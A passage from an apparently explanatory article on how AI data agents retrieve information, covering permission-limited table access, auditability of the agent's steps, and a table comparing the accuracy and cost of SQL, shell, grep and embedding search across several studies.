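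If an employee doesn't have permission to use the best table, the agent tells them so or uses another table they can access. Two people could therefore ask the same question and get answers from different data. To help employees check answers, OpenAI lists the agent's assumptions and steps and links to its query results. An auditor would need the same information, along with the notes the agent retrieved.

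A company could avoid the problem by letting the agent read only the schema, but the answers would probably get worse. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding one document to the table definitions raised Opus's accuracy from 54.6% to 71.2% and added at most 1,500 input tokens. Saving that document with the query would add little overhead in comparison.

### Measured costs by type of data

The studies used different questions and models, so scores in one row of this table can't be compared with scores in another.

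| Data and task | What researchers measured | What they didn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and finding records with clear fields | SQL: 100% correct, 156,000 tokens. Shell: 52.7%, 1.06 million tokens, before fixes (Goyal) | Other kinds of records |
| Tables whose rules are in documents | With search tools: 86.6%, 102,000 input tokens per correct answer. With files and a shell: 88.8%, 226,000 tokens. Both had SQL (Zhang and colleagues) | An agent without SQL |
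| Calculations from long reports | Claude Opus 4.6 with file search: 57.1%, $8.61 per question. With embedding search: 45.9%, $19.60 (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues) | SQL on the same figures |
| Facts in chat histories | Grep ahead of embedding search in ten of ten combinations, or five of ten when results went to a file (Sen and colleagues) | SQL, and cost in tokens |
| Facts in company documents | Keyword search 68.8%, shell 60.6%, embedding search 51.4% (Sun and colleagues) | SQL, and cost in tokens |
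| Embedding search inside SQL | 19 milliseconds on 240,000 passages, with SQL errors in about 4% of agents' queries (Delmas) | Accuracy compared with other search systems |
| Building tables from documents | $178 to convert 89,000 pages to structured text (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues) | Designing, checking and updating the tables |
| Counting across thousands of documents | Nothing in these studies | Semantic operators, extracted tables and free retrieval on the same questions |
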